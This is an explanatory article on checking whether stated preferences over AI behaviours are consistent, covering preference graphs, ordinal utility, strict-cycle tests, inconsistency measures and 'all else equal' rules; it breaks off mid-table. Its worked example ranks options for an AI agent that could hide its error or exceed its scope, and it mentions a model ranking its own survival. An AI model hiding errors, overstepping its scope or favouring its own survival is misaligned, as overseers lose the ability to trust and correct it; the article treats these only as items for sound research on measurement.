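# Testing whether stated preferences over AI behaviours are consistent: preference graphs, ordinal utility and the "all else equal" assumption

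## Stated preferences, preference graphs and ordinal utility

A stated preference is one that a person or machine reports when asked, for example, whether a chatbot should answer a question about drug doses or refuse. Researchers who collect many such answers about AI behaviour often want to know whether the answers are consistent, meaning that a single ranking from best to worst could agree with all of them. To test this, they draw each option as a point and each answer as an arrow between two points. Contradictory answers form a closed loop of arrows. The concepts used in this test come from decision theory, the study of the reasoning behind choices.

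### Two sources of answers

Some stated preferences over AI behaviours come from people. In its collective alignment study, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, asked participants to rank four possible responses to a prompt. It then compared their preferences with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and looked for places where the text was unclear or where the public wanted a different principle. People's comparisons can also be used to train a system directly. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or a game-playing program, and trained the system towards the behaviour the contractors preferred.

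Consistency matters because someone has to build a system from the answers. Suppose the answers for one situation are that behaviour A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A. Whichever behaviour the system produces, one of the answers ranks another above it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* entry says that cyclic preferences like these do not guide choice at all. A crowd can produce such a cycle even if every member is consistent, because a different majority may decide each pair. The written specifications behind language models can also contain contradictions. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 work by Zhang and colleagues that exposed such contradictions by presenting models with explicit trade-offs between values.

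The other source is the models themselves. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" or "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and asked 23 language models to choose between many pairs of them. The aim is to find out what a model values, not to build a product from its answers, so inconsistency causes a different problem. If a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, its answers don't form a ranking, and a claim such as "this model ranks its own survival above a stranger's" has no definite meaning.

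Both kinds of answer differ from a revealed preference, which an observer infers from what somebody does. A person may say that privacy comes first and then hand over a phone number for a discount. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one can read an answer either as a report of the speaker's state of mind or as another piece of behaviour, which a wish to look good can influence. For machines, the entry allows only preferences that an observer reconstructs from choices, with no claim about mental states.

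Stated and revealed preferences are hard to separate in language models because a model's "action" in most studies is also a piece of text. Mazeika and colleagues describe their method as asking for stated preferences, but in an appendix they call the results revealed preferences. Mahajan and colleagues distinguish the two by context. In their terms, a model states a preference when it compares two values in the abstract, such as truthfulness and privacy, and reveals one when it picks an action in a detailed dilemma where the two conflict. This convention is workable, though choosing an action in a written dilemma still differs from carrying it out.

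### From answers to arrows

A user might ask a chatbot for the largest safe dose of a common painkiller. The chatbot could give the dose with a warning about liver damage (Warn), give the dose alone (Plain), or decline to answer (Refuse). These responses are outcomes, the general term for the things a respondent, human or machine, is asked to compare. Each outcome is a node in a directed graph, which is a set of points with arrows between some of them. A respondent can stand in one of four relations to a pair of outcomes.

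| Relation | What the respondent holds | Example | In the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak preference | x is at least as good as y | Warn is at least as good as Plain | a weak edge from Warn to Plain |
| Strict preference | x is better than y | Plain is better than Refuse | a strict edge from Plain to Refuse |
| Indifference | x and y are equally good | a warning before the dose is as good as the same warning after it | weak edges in both directions |
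| Preferential gap | no ranking of x and y, not even as equals | no verdict between an assistant that reports its employer's suspected fraud and one that keeps the employer's files confidential | no edge |

Decision theorists usually start from weak preference ("at least as good as") and use it to define strict preference and indifference. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* entry, x is strictly better than y if x is at least as good as y and y is not at least as good as x; the two are equal if each is at least as good as the other. These definitions work when all of somebody's preferences are known, but a list of answers is rarely complete. A respondent who has said only that Warn is at least as good as Plain has not denied the reverse, so a single weak edge leaves open whether Warn is better or equal. The graph therefore needs a separate kind of edge for "better".

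Mazeika and colleagues describe a simpler graph, in which every arrow stands for a strict preference and a gap is a missing arrow. Because equally ranked outcomes also have no arrow between them, the graph doesn't show whether a respondent considers two outcomes equally good or cannot rank them. No preference graph shows whether a respondent declined to rank a pair or was never asked about it. Unasked pairs are common because the number of pairs grows quickly, from 3 for 3 outcomes to 124,750 for 500. For large sets, Mazeika and colleagues asked a model about only some of the pairs, using a procedure to select the comparisons expected to be most informative.

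Two properties turn a collection of pairwise preferences into a ranking.

Completeness means that, for any two outcomes, the respondent either prefers one or ranks them equally. A respondent who ranks Warn, Plain and Refuse against one another has complete preferences over those three. If we add the two assistants from the fraud example and the respondent does not rank them against each other, the preferences are no longer complete. Many philosophers hold that rationality does not require ranking every pair, though this is disputed.

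Transitivity means that if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. Somebody who ranks Warn at least as high as Plain, and Plain at least as high as Refuse, must therefore rank Warn at least as high as Refuse. If they also say that Refuse is better than Warn, no single ranking can fit all three answers. Mazeika and colleagues call preferences "coherent" if they are both complete and transitive. This is a weak requirement, since a respondent who consistently ranked Refuse first for every medical question, or consistently preferred harmful answers, would meet it.

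### Ordinal utility

An ordinal utility represents a ranking by assigning a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes and equal numbers for equally good ones. Only the order of the numbers has meaning. If a respondent ranks Warn above Plain and Plain above Refuse, then (3, 2, 1) and (100, 5, 0) both represent that ranking.

Only the order of these numbers is meaningful. In the first set, the step from Plain to Warn is as large as the step from Refuse to Plain; in the second, it is nineteen times as large. Both sets represent the same answers, so the answers contain no information about the size of either step. Averages of the numbers are uninformative for the same reason. In the first set, the average of the top and bottom numbers is 2, the same as Plain's number, which might suggest that a chatbot that warns half the time and refuses half the time is as good as one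 that always gives the bare dose. In the second set, the average is 50, far above Plain's 5, which would suggest that the mixture is better. The respondent never said anything about such a mixture, so averaging the numbers can't show how they would rank it.

For a finite set of outcomes, an ordinal utility exists exactly when the preferences are complete and transitive. One such utility assigns each outcome the number of outcomes it is at least as good as, including itself. Warn gets 3, Plain 2 and Refuse 1. If x is better than y, transitivity guarantees that x is at least as good as everything counted for y. The count for x also includes x itself, which the count for y does not, so x gets the higher number. Two equally good outcomes get the same number. Conversely, no assignment of numbers can represent preferences with a gap or a loop, because any two numbers can be compared and "greater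 than" never runs in a circle.

A list of answers with some pairs missing can be extended to a complete ranking exactly when its graph contains no strict cycle, which is a closed path of arrows with at least one strict edge.

To learn how much better one outcome is than another, a researcher has to ask a different kind of question, usually one about a lottery. The researcher sets the utility of the best outcome, Warn, at 1 and the worst, Refuse, at 0, then asks the respondent to compare Plain with a gamble that yields Warn with some probability and Refuse otherwise. If the respondent is indifferent when the probability of Warn is 0.75, Plain has a utility of 0.75. This scale is called cardinal utility. Its zero and unit are still arbitrary (with Refuse at 1 and Warn at 5, Plain is at 4), but the relative sizes of the differences between outcomes are meaningful, and so are averages. This assumes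 that the respondent values a gamble at the probability-weighted average of its prizes' utilities.

Surveys sometimes try to measure the strength of preferences more directly. In a follow-up that started from the prompts of its collective alignment study, OpenAI showed participants six criteria that a response might meet and had them rate each from -10 to 10. The sign gives the direction, and the size is meant to capture how much the participant cares. But nothing shows that one participant's 8 is as strong as another's, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even cardinal utilities from lotteries do not allow comparisons between people. A consistency test uses only the order of preferences, so it needs neither their strength nor such comparisons.

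### Forced choice questions

Most of the arrows in preference graphs for language models come from forced-choice questions, which allow only "A" or "B" as an answer. Mazeika and colleagues present the two options as observations about the state of the world and ask, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" The model must reply with a single letter. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) uses the same wording but adds a version that lets the model reason at length before choosing a letter.

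Forced-choice questions are convenient because each one yields an arrow in the preference graph, and a program can read the answer without interpretation. But respondents can't report indifference, a gap in their preferences, or an unwillingness to answer, and a mild leaning produces the same letter as a firm conviction. The format also makes preferences look complete, since a respondent who must always choose will seem to have ranked every pair. Worse, it can create false contradictions. If a respondent is indifferent among three outcomes and picks a letter at random for each pair, the three answers have eight equally likely combinations. Two of these are loops, so a consistent respondent would look inconsistent a quarter of the time.

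One remedy is to repeat each question and swap the order of the options. Mazeika and colleagues did both, and found that models sometimes chose the same letter whichever option it stood for. Offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders. It chose the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car when it was $1,000. They interpret the repeated "A" as the model's way of expressing indifference, and point out that a fitted utility predicts a model's other choices better when such a split is counted as fifty-fifty. This interpretation is plausible for money and cars, but it doesn't rule out a gap in the ranking, because a respondent with no ranking of the two options might also default to one letter.

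Offering more answer options is the more direct remedy, and an old one. Christiano and colleagues let their contractors say that two clips were equally good or that they could not compare them. The researchers recorded "equally good" as an even split between the clips and left out "cannot compare" answers, so pairs that contractors could not compare were indistinguishable in the data from pairs they had never been asked about.

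Mahajan and colleagues let 24 language models answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" when comparing pairs drawn from 16 values. The share of these neutral answers ranged from 48.2% to 100%, depending on the model. A forced choice would have turned each of them into an arrow in the preference graph. "Depends" is hard to classify because the model's preferences may have a gap, or the question may have left out something that matters.

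Two other studies suggest that forced answers are less arbitrary than this makes them sound. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) gave 13 models conflicting information from different kinds of source and added the option "Can't be answered", which most models seldom chose. The preferences among sources stayed transitive in all 13 models, and 11 kept the same order as under forced choice. In tests for social bias, *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) added "Prefer not to answer" and found that the remaining definite answers closely matched the forced ones. Neither study asked about values in the abstract, where Mahajan and colleagues found so much neutrality, so the results may not apply there. Together, the three studies suggest that forced choice is more likely to add arrows where a respondent has no settled preference than to reverse arrows where it has one.

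## How the cycle check works

Suppose an AI agent has made an error during a task, and a survey asks a respondent to compare five things it could do next. It could report its error (a), hide its error (b), stop and ask for instructions (c), refuse to continue (d), or exceed its scope (e), for instance by changing files that nobody asked it to touch. The respondent makes five statements:

- a is better than b;
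- a is at least as good as c;
- c is at least as good as d;
- d is at least as good as a;
- c is better than e.

A researcher can check whether one ranking could agree with all five statements by looking for a strict cycle, instead of trying out rankings. The statements contain a closed path, from a to c to d and back to a, but its three edges are all weak, so the list passes.

### The consistency theorem

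Given any list of weak and strict statements about a finite set of outcomes, an ordinal utility u satisfies the list if u(x) ≥ u(y) for every weak edge from x to y, and u(x) > u(y) for every strict edge. Such a u exists exactly when the graph has no strict cycle.

To prove one half of the result, suppose u satisfies the list and the graph has a strict cycle. As we follow the arrows round the cycle, u never rises, and it falls at the strict edge. The starting outcome's number would then have to be lower than itself, which is impossible.

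For the other half, suppose there is no strict cycle. Adapting the count we used for complete rankings, let u(x) be the number of outcomes reachable from x by following arrows, including x itself. If an arrow runs from x to y, everything reachable from y is also reachable from x, so u(x) ≥ u(y). If the arrow is strict, x is not reachable from y, because a path from y back to x would close a strict cycle. Then x is counted in u(x) but not in u(y), which gives u(x) > u(y). So u satisfies every statement on the list.

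In the example, a, c and d each reach all five behaviours and get the number 5, while b and e reach only themselves and get 1.

In 1930 Edward Szpilrajn proved that any transitive strict ranking that leaves some pairs uncompared can be extended to one that compares every pair. Kotaro Suzumura showed in 1976 that preferences can be extended to a complete, transitive ranking exactly when no cycle contains a strict preference. This condition is weaker than transitivity and is now known as Suzumura consistency. Bossert and Suzumura's *Consistency, Choice and Rationality* (2009) proves the theorem by adding every comparison that follows by transitivity and then applying a version of Szpilrajn's result. The proof also covers infinite sets, where it relies on the axiom of choice. Zeller and Stevens's *Order Extension and Szpilrajn's Theorem* (2025) gives a computer-checked version.

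A survey has finitely many outcomes, so the absence of strict cycles guarantees that a utility function exists. *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences* (Gorno and Monteiro, 2025) shows that the guarantee extends to infinitely many outcomes if they can be listed one after another, but not in general. In its classic counterexample, each outcome is a pair of numbers between 0 and 1, and the second number matters only when the first numbers are equal. This ranking is complete and transitive, but no real-valued utility function represents it.

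The textbook theorem does not apply directly to a list of answers. Bossert and Suzumura use the standard definition to derive strict preference from a single relation, "at least as good as". Under that definition, a respondent who says that a is at least as good as b, and never says the reverse, counts as strictly preferring a to b. The harmless loop through a, c and d would then become a strict cycle. The single relation can also hide a contradiction. If a respondent says that a is better than b, and later that b is at least as good as a, the relation contains both comparisons and so shows a tie.

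Keeping the strict edges of a preference graph separate avoids both errors. Gorno and Monteiro describe this form as an order pair (R, P), where R contains all the edges and P only the strict ones, and they credit it to the economists Christopher Chambers and Federico Echenique. The pair is acyclic if no chain of edges in R ends with an edge in P back to its start. The proof above applies to order pairs unchanged. Recent work, such as *Revealed Convex Preference* (2026), still uses them.

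### The algorithm

Counting reachable outcomes works well for proving the theorem, but it is a slow way to run the test. The usual algorithm finds strongly connected components instead. Two outcomes belong to the same component if each is reachable from the other, and an outcome that shares no cycle with any other forms its own component.

1. Find the components.
2. Look at each strict edge. If both its ends lie in the same component, stop and report failure, because a path leads back from its end to its start.
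3. Otherwise, treat each component as a single point. The arrows between these points cannot form a loop, since components on a loop would have been one component.
4. Number the points from the bottom. A component with no outgoing arrows gets 1, and any other gets one more than the highest number among the components it points to.

Robert Tarjan's 1972 algorithm finds all the components in a single pass through the graph. The remaining steps also process each outcome and each statement a fixed number of times, so the running time grows in proportion to the number of outcomes plus the number of statements. With the 500 outcomes Mazeika and colleagues used, a laptop can check even a complete set of comparisons in a fraction of a second. The check is fast partly because it never lists the cycles, whose number can grow exponentially with the number of outcomes.

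For the five statements, the components are {a, c, d}, {b} and {e}. The strict edges, a to b and c to e, both leave the first component, so the list passes. Step 4 assigns 1 to b and e, and 2 to a, c and d.

Now suppose the respondent adds that b is at least as good as d. This creates a path from b through d to a, so b joins the first component. The strict edge from a to b now lies inside that component, so the list fails the check. To explain the failure, the researcher can search for the shortest path from b back to a and show the respondent the loop: reporting is better than hiding, hiding is at least as good as refusing, and refusing is at least as good as reporting. The loop does not include any of the statements about c.

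### What the numbers mean

In the list that passes, a, c and d share one number, and b and e share another. The first tie is unavoidable, since any utility that satisfies the list has u(a) ≥ u(c) ≥ u(d) ≥ u(a). The second tie comes only from the algorithm, which gave both b and e the number 1. No path connects them, and the respondent never compared hiding an error with exceeding scope. If a, c and d all get 3, the list allows 2 for b and 1 for e, or the other way round, so b and e's equal numbers are not evidence of indifference. Gorno and Monteiro note that, in general, such a utility cannot distinguish indifferent outcomes from unranked ones.

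The choice of algorithm can affect which number an outcome gets. Lahiri (2002), in *A Simple Proof of Suzumura's Extension Theorem for Finite Domains With Applications*, assigns numbers from the top down. He removes every outcome that has nothing strictly above it, gives those outcomes the highest number, and repeats the step on what is left. For the five behaviours, this produces the same numbers as before. If the survey contains a sixth behaviour that nobody has compared with anything, Lahiri's procedure gives it the highest number, along with a, c and d, while numbering from the bottom gives it the same number as b and e.

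It is safer to read conclusions from the paths. In a graph that passes:

- if x and y lie in the same component, every satisfactory utility gives them the same number;
- if a path from x to y contains a strict edge, x is higher in all of them;
- if paths run from x to y with only weak edges, and none runs back, x is at least as high;
- if no path runs either way, x can be higher, lower or equal.

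### Acyclicity, SARP and GARP

A weaker test checks only for cycles in which every edge is strict. Decision theorists call a relation that passes this test acyclic. No ranking satisfies all six statements about the agent, but they pass this test because their only strict edges, from a to b and from c to e, do not connect.

For some purposes acyclicity is enough. Bossert and Suzumura prove that any finite set of outcomes ranked by an acyclic relation has at least one outcome to which no other is strictly preferred. A developer who needs only one behaviour that no statement ranks strictly below another could use this weaker test. In *On Some Weakened Forms of Transitivity in the Logic of Norms*, Parent reaches a related result about obligations. In the logic he studies, something is obligatory in a situation if it holds in all the best ways that situation could turn out. The same inferences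 are valid in the basic system whether the ranking is transitive, Suzumura consistent, merely acyclic or none of these. The stronger condition matters when somebody wants to assign numbers to all the outcomes.

Economists also defend Suzumura consistency with the money pump, a series of trades that leaves a person with what they started with and less money. Suppose somebody owns a and accepts any trade for something at least as good. By the six statements, they would swap a for d, swap d for b, then pay a small sum to swap b for a. One strict edge in the cycle is enough for the pump to work, so acyclicity does not prevent it. The argument assumes that the person accepts trades between equally good options, which they could decline.

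The strong test faces a more serious objection. A respondent may see no difference between a 100-word answer and a 101-word one, or at any other one-word step up to 300, but clearly prefer 100 words to 300. If each "no difference" becomes a pair of weak edges, the graph contains a strict cycle. The mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce made this point in 1956 with cups of coffee that differ by tiny amounts of sugar. Gorno and Monteiro acknowledge that their theory does not cover such preferences. Numbers can still represent them if x counts as better than y only when x's number is higher by some minimum amount. A failed check therefore shows that no ordinal utility fits the statements as recorded, but not that the respondent is confused.

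Economists use the same conditions to test shopping data. In revealed preference theory, a shopper who buys bundle x when bundle y would have cost no more reveals a weak preference for x over y. If y would have cost less, the preference is strict, assuming that more is better, because the shopper could have bought y and had money left for something extra. *Testing Consumer Rationality using Perfect Graphs and Oriented Discs* (2015) represents these comparisons as a directed graph with a node for each purchase.

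Paul Samuelson's weak axiom of 1938 forbids only direct reversals, in which x is revealed preferred to y and y to x. In 1950, Hendrik Houthakker extended the ban to longer cycles with the strong axiom of revealed preference (SARP), which forbids every cycle between different bundles, including those with no strict edge. The generalised axiom (GARP) forbids only cycles with a strict edge, so it is Suzumura consistency applied to purchases. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) explains that GARP suits a shopper who may have several equally good best bundles, while SARP suits one who always has a single best bundle. The table shows how the conditions treat the behaviours if each statement counts as a revealed preference.

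| Condition | What it forbids | The five statements | With "b is at least as good as d" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acyclicity | a cycle in which every edge is strict | pass | pass |
| Suzumura consistency, GARP | a cycle with at least one strict edge | pass | fail |
| SARP | any cycle between different outcomes | fail | fail |

Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that shopping data satisfy GARP exactly when some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility explains every purchase. His theorem gives more than an ordinal ranking of the purchases because prices and quantities carry more information than bare statements of preference. It also turns the test into a linear programme, an optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. Plain acyclicity is a weaker test that forbids only cycles among strict preferences. Dziewulski and colleagues add that data pass it exactly when a model of approximate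 utility maximisation can explain them, which gives some support to using it for respondents who cannot tell small differences apart.

Their survey also explains that if we assume nothing about what shoppers want, every possible set of purchases is consistent, because a shopper who is indifferent between all bundles could have made it. Likewise, a list of stated preferences that contains only "at least as good as" can never fail the cycle check, because giving every outcome the same number satisfies it. At the other extreme, a researcher who records each forced choice as a strict edge applies something close to SARP, which is why forced choice can create false contradictions. The wording of the questions and the coding of the answers determine how much a pass or a failure means.

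### When it is enough to check threes

Many studies look only for cycles of three. This shortcut is valid if the respondent has strictly ranked every pair, because any cycle then implies a cycle of three.

To prove this, take a shortest cycle and suppose it has four or more outcomes: the respondent prefers x₁ to x₂, x₂ to x₃, and so on, until the last is preferred to x₁. The respondent has also compared x₁ with x₃. If they prefer x₃, then x₁, x₂ and x₃ form a cycle of three. If they prefer x₁, removing x₂ leaves a cycle with one fewer outcome. In both cases there is a cycle shorter than the shortest one, which is a contradiction. A cycle of two is impossible because each pair has only one answer, so the shortest cycle has exactly three outcomes.

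The argument still works if the respondent ranks some pairs as equal. We label the outcomes of a strict cycle so that a strict edge runs from x₁ to x₂, and compare x₁ and x₃ as before. If x₃ is at least as good as x₁, the first three outcomes form a strict cycle. Otherwise x₁ is strictly better than x₃, and skipping x₂ leaves a shorter strict cycle.

Checking only sets of three outcomes can miss a cycle when some pairs have not been compared. Suppose w is better than x, x than y, y than z, and z than w, and nobody has compared w with y or x with z. The graph has a strict cycle of four outcomes, but no set of three contains a cycle, because each lacks at least one comparison. *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* (2019) gives an example with purchases. A shopper spends 13 on the first bundle when the second would also have cost 13, 16 on the second when the third would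 have cost 16, and 13 on the third when the fourth would have cost 13. She then spends 26.8 on the fourth when the first would have cost 26.1. The four purchases violate GARP, although any three of them satisfy it. She could not have afforded the third bundle when she bought the first, or the first when she bought the third. The same is true of the second and fourth, so her purchases do not compare either pair.

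Economists have a series of axioms that rule out progressively longer preference cycles. In *The Combinatorial World (of Auctions) According to GARP* (2015), the k-th axiom forbids cycles of up to k steps, and GARP is all of these axioms together. A check for cycles of three therefore tests only an early axiom in the series.

Large surveys of language models usually leave some pairs out. If a researcher asks about a random tenth of the pairs, only about one triple in a thousand has all three comparisons. The component algorithm doesn't need complete triples and finds strict cycles of any length, so there is little reason to use the shortcut for a yes-or-no answer.

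### Measuring how inconsistent a graph is

A yes-or-no verdict becomes less useful as the set of outcomes grows, because one careless answer among thousands can cause a failure. The researcher then needs to know how bad the inconsistency is. Failure can be almost certain when the preferences being checked are those of a group's majority. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) study reward models, which are trained on people's comparisons to score a language model's responses. They prove that a reward model can represent the majority's preferences if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle, a loop in which a majority prefers each response to the next. They then assume that at least three people each rank the responses at random, with some responses likelier than others to come first. Under this assumption, the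 probability of at least one such cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows.

The most common measure is the share of triples that form a cycle. If the respondent has strictly ranked every pair, the number of cycles can be calculated from how many comparisons each outcome wins. A triple without a cycle contains exactly one outcome that beats the other two, so an outcome with w wins accounts for w(w − 1)/2 such triples. Adding these up over all n outcomes and subtracting the sum from the total number of triples, n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6, gives the number of cycles.

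Answers given at random produce cycles in a quarter of the triples, and for large sets no pattern of answers can produce a much larger share. With an odd number n of outcomes, the maximum share is (n + 1)/(4(n − 2)), which is 50% for five outcomes but only 25.8% for 99. A language model's cycle rate over many outcomes should therefore be compared with 25%, and a rate of 10% shows much less consistency than it seems to.

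Another measure is the smallest number of statements the respondent would have to withdraw for the graph to pass. It is easy to interpret and also works when pairs are missing, but it can be slow to compute. The problem is NP-hard even if every pair has a strict ranking, so no known method is fast on all large cases, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Trying every possible ranking takes 3.6 million attempts for 10 outcomes and more than 2 × 10¹⁸ for 20. Better algorithms handle many larger sets, and a lower bound is often easy to get. For example, if the graph has three strict cycles and no two of them share a statement, the respondent must withdraw at least three statements.

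The measures can give very different results. Suppose a respondent states a strict preference between every pair of 500 outcomes, and her answers follow a perfect order except that she prefers the last outcome to the first. All 500 outcomes now lie in a single component, which would suggest total confusion. Yet only 498 of the 20.7 million triples are cyclic (0.0024%), and withdrawing that one statement removes them all. The number of withdrawals describes this case best, and the size of the component describes it worst. If the slip had been between two neighbours in the order, it would have changed the ranking slightly without causing a cycle, and none of these measures detects mistakes that leave the answers consistent.

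### Repairing an inconsistent graph

A researcher who needs a ranking may want to repair a graph that fails the check. One approach is to make the fewest changes needed for the graph to pass, which minimises the graph edit distance. A change can withdraw a statement, reverse it, or weaken "better than" to "at least as good as", and the researcher can weight some changes more heavily than others. Finding the smallest repair is NP-hard in general, because minimising withdrawals alone is already NP-hard.

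Finding the smallest repair is quick for a small graph such as the one with six statements, but several repairs can tie for smallest. If the permitted changes are withdrawing a statement or weakening a strict one, four different repairs of that graph each need only one change.

| Change | Resulting ranking |
|---|---|
| Withdraw "b is at least as good as d" | a, c and d tie, above b and e |
| Withdraw "d is at least as good as a" | a is above b and d; b and c are at least as good as d; c is above e |
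| Withdraw "a is better than b" | b is at least as good as a, c and d, which tie above e |
| Weaken "a is better than b" | a, b, c and d tie, above e |

Under the last two repairs, hiding an error is at least as good as reporting it. The respondent said that reporting is better, and may well be surer of that than of any other statement. The edit distance does not help choose between the repairs.

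Even a unique smallest repair can remove the wrong statement. Suppose the agent could also note its error in a log that nobody reads (f), and the respondent adds that b is at least as good as f, and f at least as good as a. Two loops now lead from a to b and back, one through d and one through f, and the only statement they share is that reporting is better than hiding. Withdrawing that statement breaks both loops, while every other repair by withdrawal takes at least two changes. The smallest repair therefore removes the respondent's firmest conviction because two offhand remarks conflict with it.

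Bossert and Suzumura's consistent closure avoids arbitrary choices. It adds the reverse of every comparison that lies on a cycle, which turns the whole component into ties, and they prove that the result is the smallest consistent relation that contains the original one. It also takes little computation, since the researcher needs only the components. But it discards a lot of preference information. For the respondent with one slip among 500 outcomes, it makes all 500 equally good. Bossert and Suzumura point out that plain acyclicity has no such unique repair, because at least one strict preference on each cycle must become a tie and nothing determines which.

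Hodge decomposition, a technique from geometry that statisticians have adapted to rankings, spreads the correction over all the answers. It requires a number for each comparison, such as how much more often a respondent chose x than y when a researcher repeated the question. It then uses least squares to give each behaviour a score, so that the differences between scores match these numbers as closely as possible. The remainder is a flow round loops. One part of it comes from triangles with all three pairs measured, and the other runs round longer loops that such triangles can't account for. The squared sizes of the scores' part and the two loop parts add up to the squared size of the original numbers, so the loops' share of that total measures inconsistency. For a loop of three with equal strengths, the best scores are all equal and the share is 100%. The share is also 100% for the loop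 of four with missing diagonals, but there it all comes from the longer-loop part, which a check of triangles would miss.

Hodge decomposition solves a system of linear equations with one unknown for each outcome, which takes under a second for 500 outcomes. Its drawback is that it assumes the strengths of preferences add up. Suppose a respondent prefers x to y, y to z and x to z, and the researcher records each answer as 1. These answers are consistent, but additive scores would need the preference for x over z to equal the sum of the other two. The best fit is therefore 2/3, 0 and −2/3, which leaves a ninth of the total squared strength as apparent inconsistency. If many pairs are missing, the fitted scores can even reverse a stated preference in a graph that passes the cycle check. Hodge decomposition therefore suits data with meaningful strengths, but is a poor way to test whether single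 forced choices are consistent.

All these methods choose which of the speaker's answers to discount without asking her. If she is available, the researcher can do better by showing her a short cycle, asking which statement she would give up, and running the check again. This takes more of her time, and she may find that none of the statements was wrong and that she had different circumstances in mind for each. General rules often produce cycles this way because each rule covers many comparisons. The researcher can't use this procedure for a majority cycle, because no single person made all the contradictory statements.

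## How "all else equal" statements become graphs

People who describe how an AI system should behave usually state general rules, such as "honest rather than dishonest, all else equal", rather than compare single behaviours. A rule like this applies to many pairs of behaviours, so a short list of rules can produce a large graph, and any cycles in it are hard to notice by reading the rules.

### One rule, many edges

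A chatbot's reply to a question about drug doses might be honest or dishonest, full or partial, and with or without a warning. These three features, with two values each, combine into eight behaviours, and each behaviour is a node of the graph. "Honest rather than dishonest, all else equal" is a ceteris paribus ("other things being equal") statement, which ranks one value of a feature above another when all other features are the same. It adds one strict edge for each of the four combinations of the other two features.

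| Better | Worse |
|---|---|
| honest, full, warning | dishonest, full, warning |
| honest, full, no warning | dishonest, full, no warning |
| honest, partial, warning | dishonest, partial, warning |
| honest, partial, no warning | dishonest, partial, no warning |

With ten two-valued features, the same rule would add 512 edges.

The rule ranks only 4 of the 28 pairs of behaviours. It doesn't compare an honest partial answer with a dishonest full one, for example, because they differ in two features. If the respondent adds "full rather than partial" and "a warning rather than none", both all else equal, the graph has 12 edges, and the paths along those edges rank 19 pairs. The other nine pairs are trade-offs, in which each behaviour is better in some respect, so the three rules don't rank them.

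Rules that mention several features can settle trade-offs between them. *Utility Functions for Ceteris Paribus Preferences*, McGeachie's 2002 master's thesis at MIT, gives an example with four two-valued features, where each outcome is written as four binary digits. One rule ranks outcomes ending in 1 above those ending in 0, all else equal. Three more rank 10 above 01 as the last two digits, 100 above 011 as the last three, and 1000 above 0111. The rules add 8, 4, 2 and 1 edges, and these 15 edges form a single chain through all 16 outcomes, from 1111 down to 0000. With twenty features, twenty rules of this kind would rank more than a million outcomes.

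### The formal definition

Logicians worked out the idea before computer scientists took it up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) entry traces it to Sören Halldén's work of 1957 and Georg Henrik von Wright's *The Logic of Preference* of 1963. The "all else equal" reading combines two of von Wright's principles. Preferring p to q means preferring "p without q" to "q without p" (expansion), and this preference must hold both when a further fact r is true on both sides and when r is false on both sides (amplification). Applying amplification to the warning and then to the length of the answer turns the rule about honesty into the four comparisons in the table. Most later systems leave amplification out because it works only for facts that p and q don't mention.

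McGeachie uses a definition from Jon Doyle and Michael Wellman. It compares pairs of outcomes, m′ and m″, that differ only in features that p or q depends on. In m′, p holds and q doesn't, while in m″, q holds and p doesn't. Then p is at least as good as q, ceteris paribus, if m′ is at least as good as m″ in every such pair. For p to be better than q, m′ must also be strictly better than m″ in at least one pair.

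This definition of "better" is weak enough that somebody who thinks honesty matters only in full answers with a warning still counts as preferring honesty. The rule then adds four weak edges and requires at least one of them to be strict. A researcher can still test this by finding the graph's components, as in the ordinary cycle check, and confirming that each strict rule has at least one edge between two different components. If every rule has one, a single numbering satisfies them all, because the component algorithm gives the start of any such edge a higher number than its end.

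McGeachie builds his graphs using the stronger reading, in which a strict rule makes all its edges strict. This is also the usual reading in computer science, and the examples below use it.

### Which things have to be equal

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difficulty with a man who prefers red wine to white, but not if the red is poisonous and the white isn't. One solution is to read "all else equal" literally, so that his preference ranks safe red above safe white and poisoned red above poisoned white, but doesn't compare poisoned red with safe white. Another is to read it as "all else normal", which excludes poisoned wine. Neither reading implies that he prefers poisoned red to safe white, but they produce different graphs, because only the literal one ranks the two poisoned wines.

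In ordinary speech, "equal" can also mean "similar enough". The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson once told his wife that a round table was better than a square one for their living room. He meant better than any square table that didn't differ significantly from the round one in height, wood, price and so on.

Even the literal reading depends on which features the researcher lists. Suppose a violent man asks a chatbot where his former partner lives. If the only features are honesty, length and warnings, the rule ranks the honest reply above the dishonest one. If the researcher adds "he finds her" as a feature, the two replies may differ in that too, in which case the rule no longer compares them. Doyle and Wellman allowed for this by letting the context determine which outcomes count as equal. Johan van Benthem, Patrick Girard and Olivier Roy (2009) instead made the list part of the statement.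 In their logic, a speaker names a set of propositions, and the preference applies only between outcomes that agree on all of them. They gave a complete set of axioms for finite lists, the only kind a survey could use. An explicit list seems safer for surveys about AI behaviour, because two respondents who agree on a rule may have different lists in mind.

### Conditional preference networks

Many rules are conditional. For example, a respondent might want a warning with a full answer but consider it clutter with a partial one. *Reasoning With Conditional Ceteris Paribus Preference Statements* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2013), originally a 1999 conference paper, introduced conditional preference networks, or CP-nets, to represent such rules.

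A CP-net is a graph of features, not of outcomes. For each feature, or variable, the respondent names the other features that affect which of its values she prefers. These are its parents, and an arrow runs from each parent to the feature. The respondent then fills in a conditional preference table, which ranks the feature's values for every combination of its parents' values, all else equal. The small network below covers length and warnings.

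| Feature | Parent | Preference |
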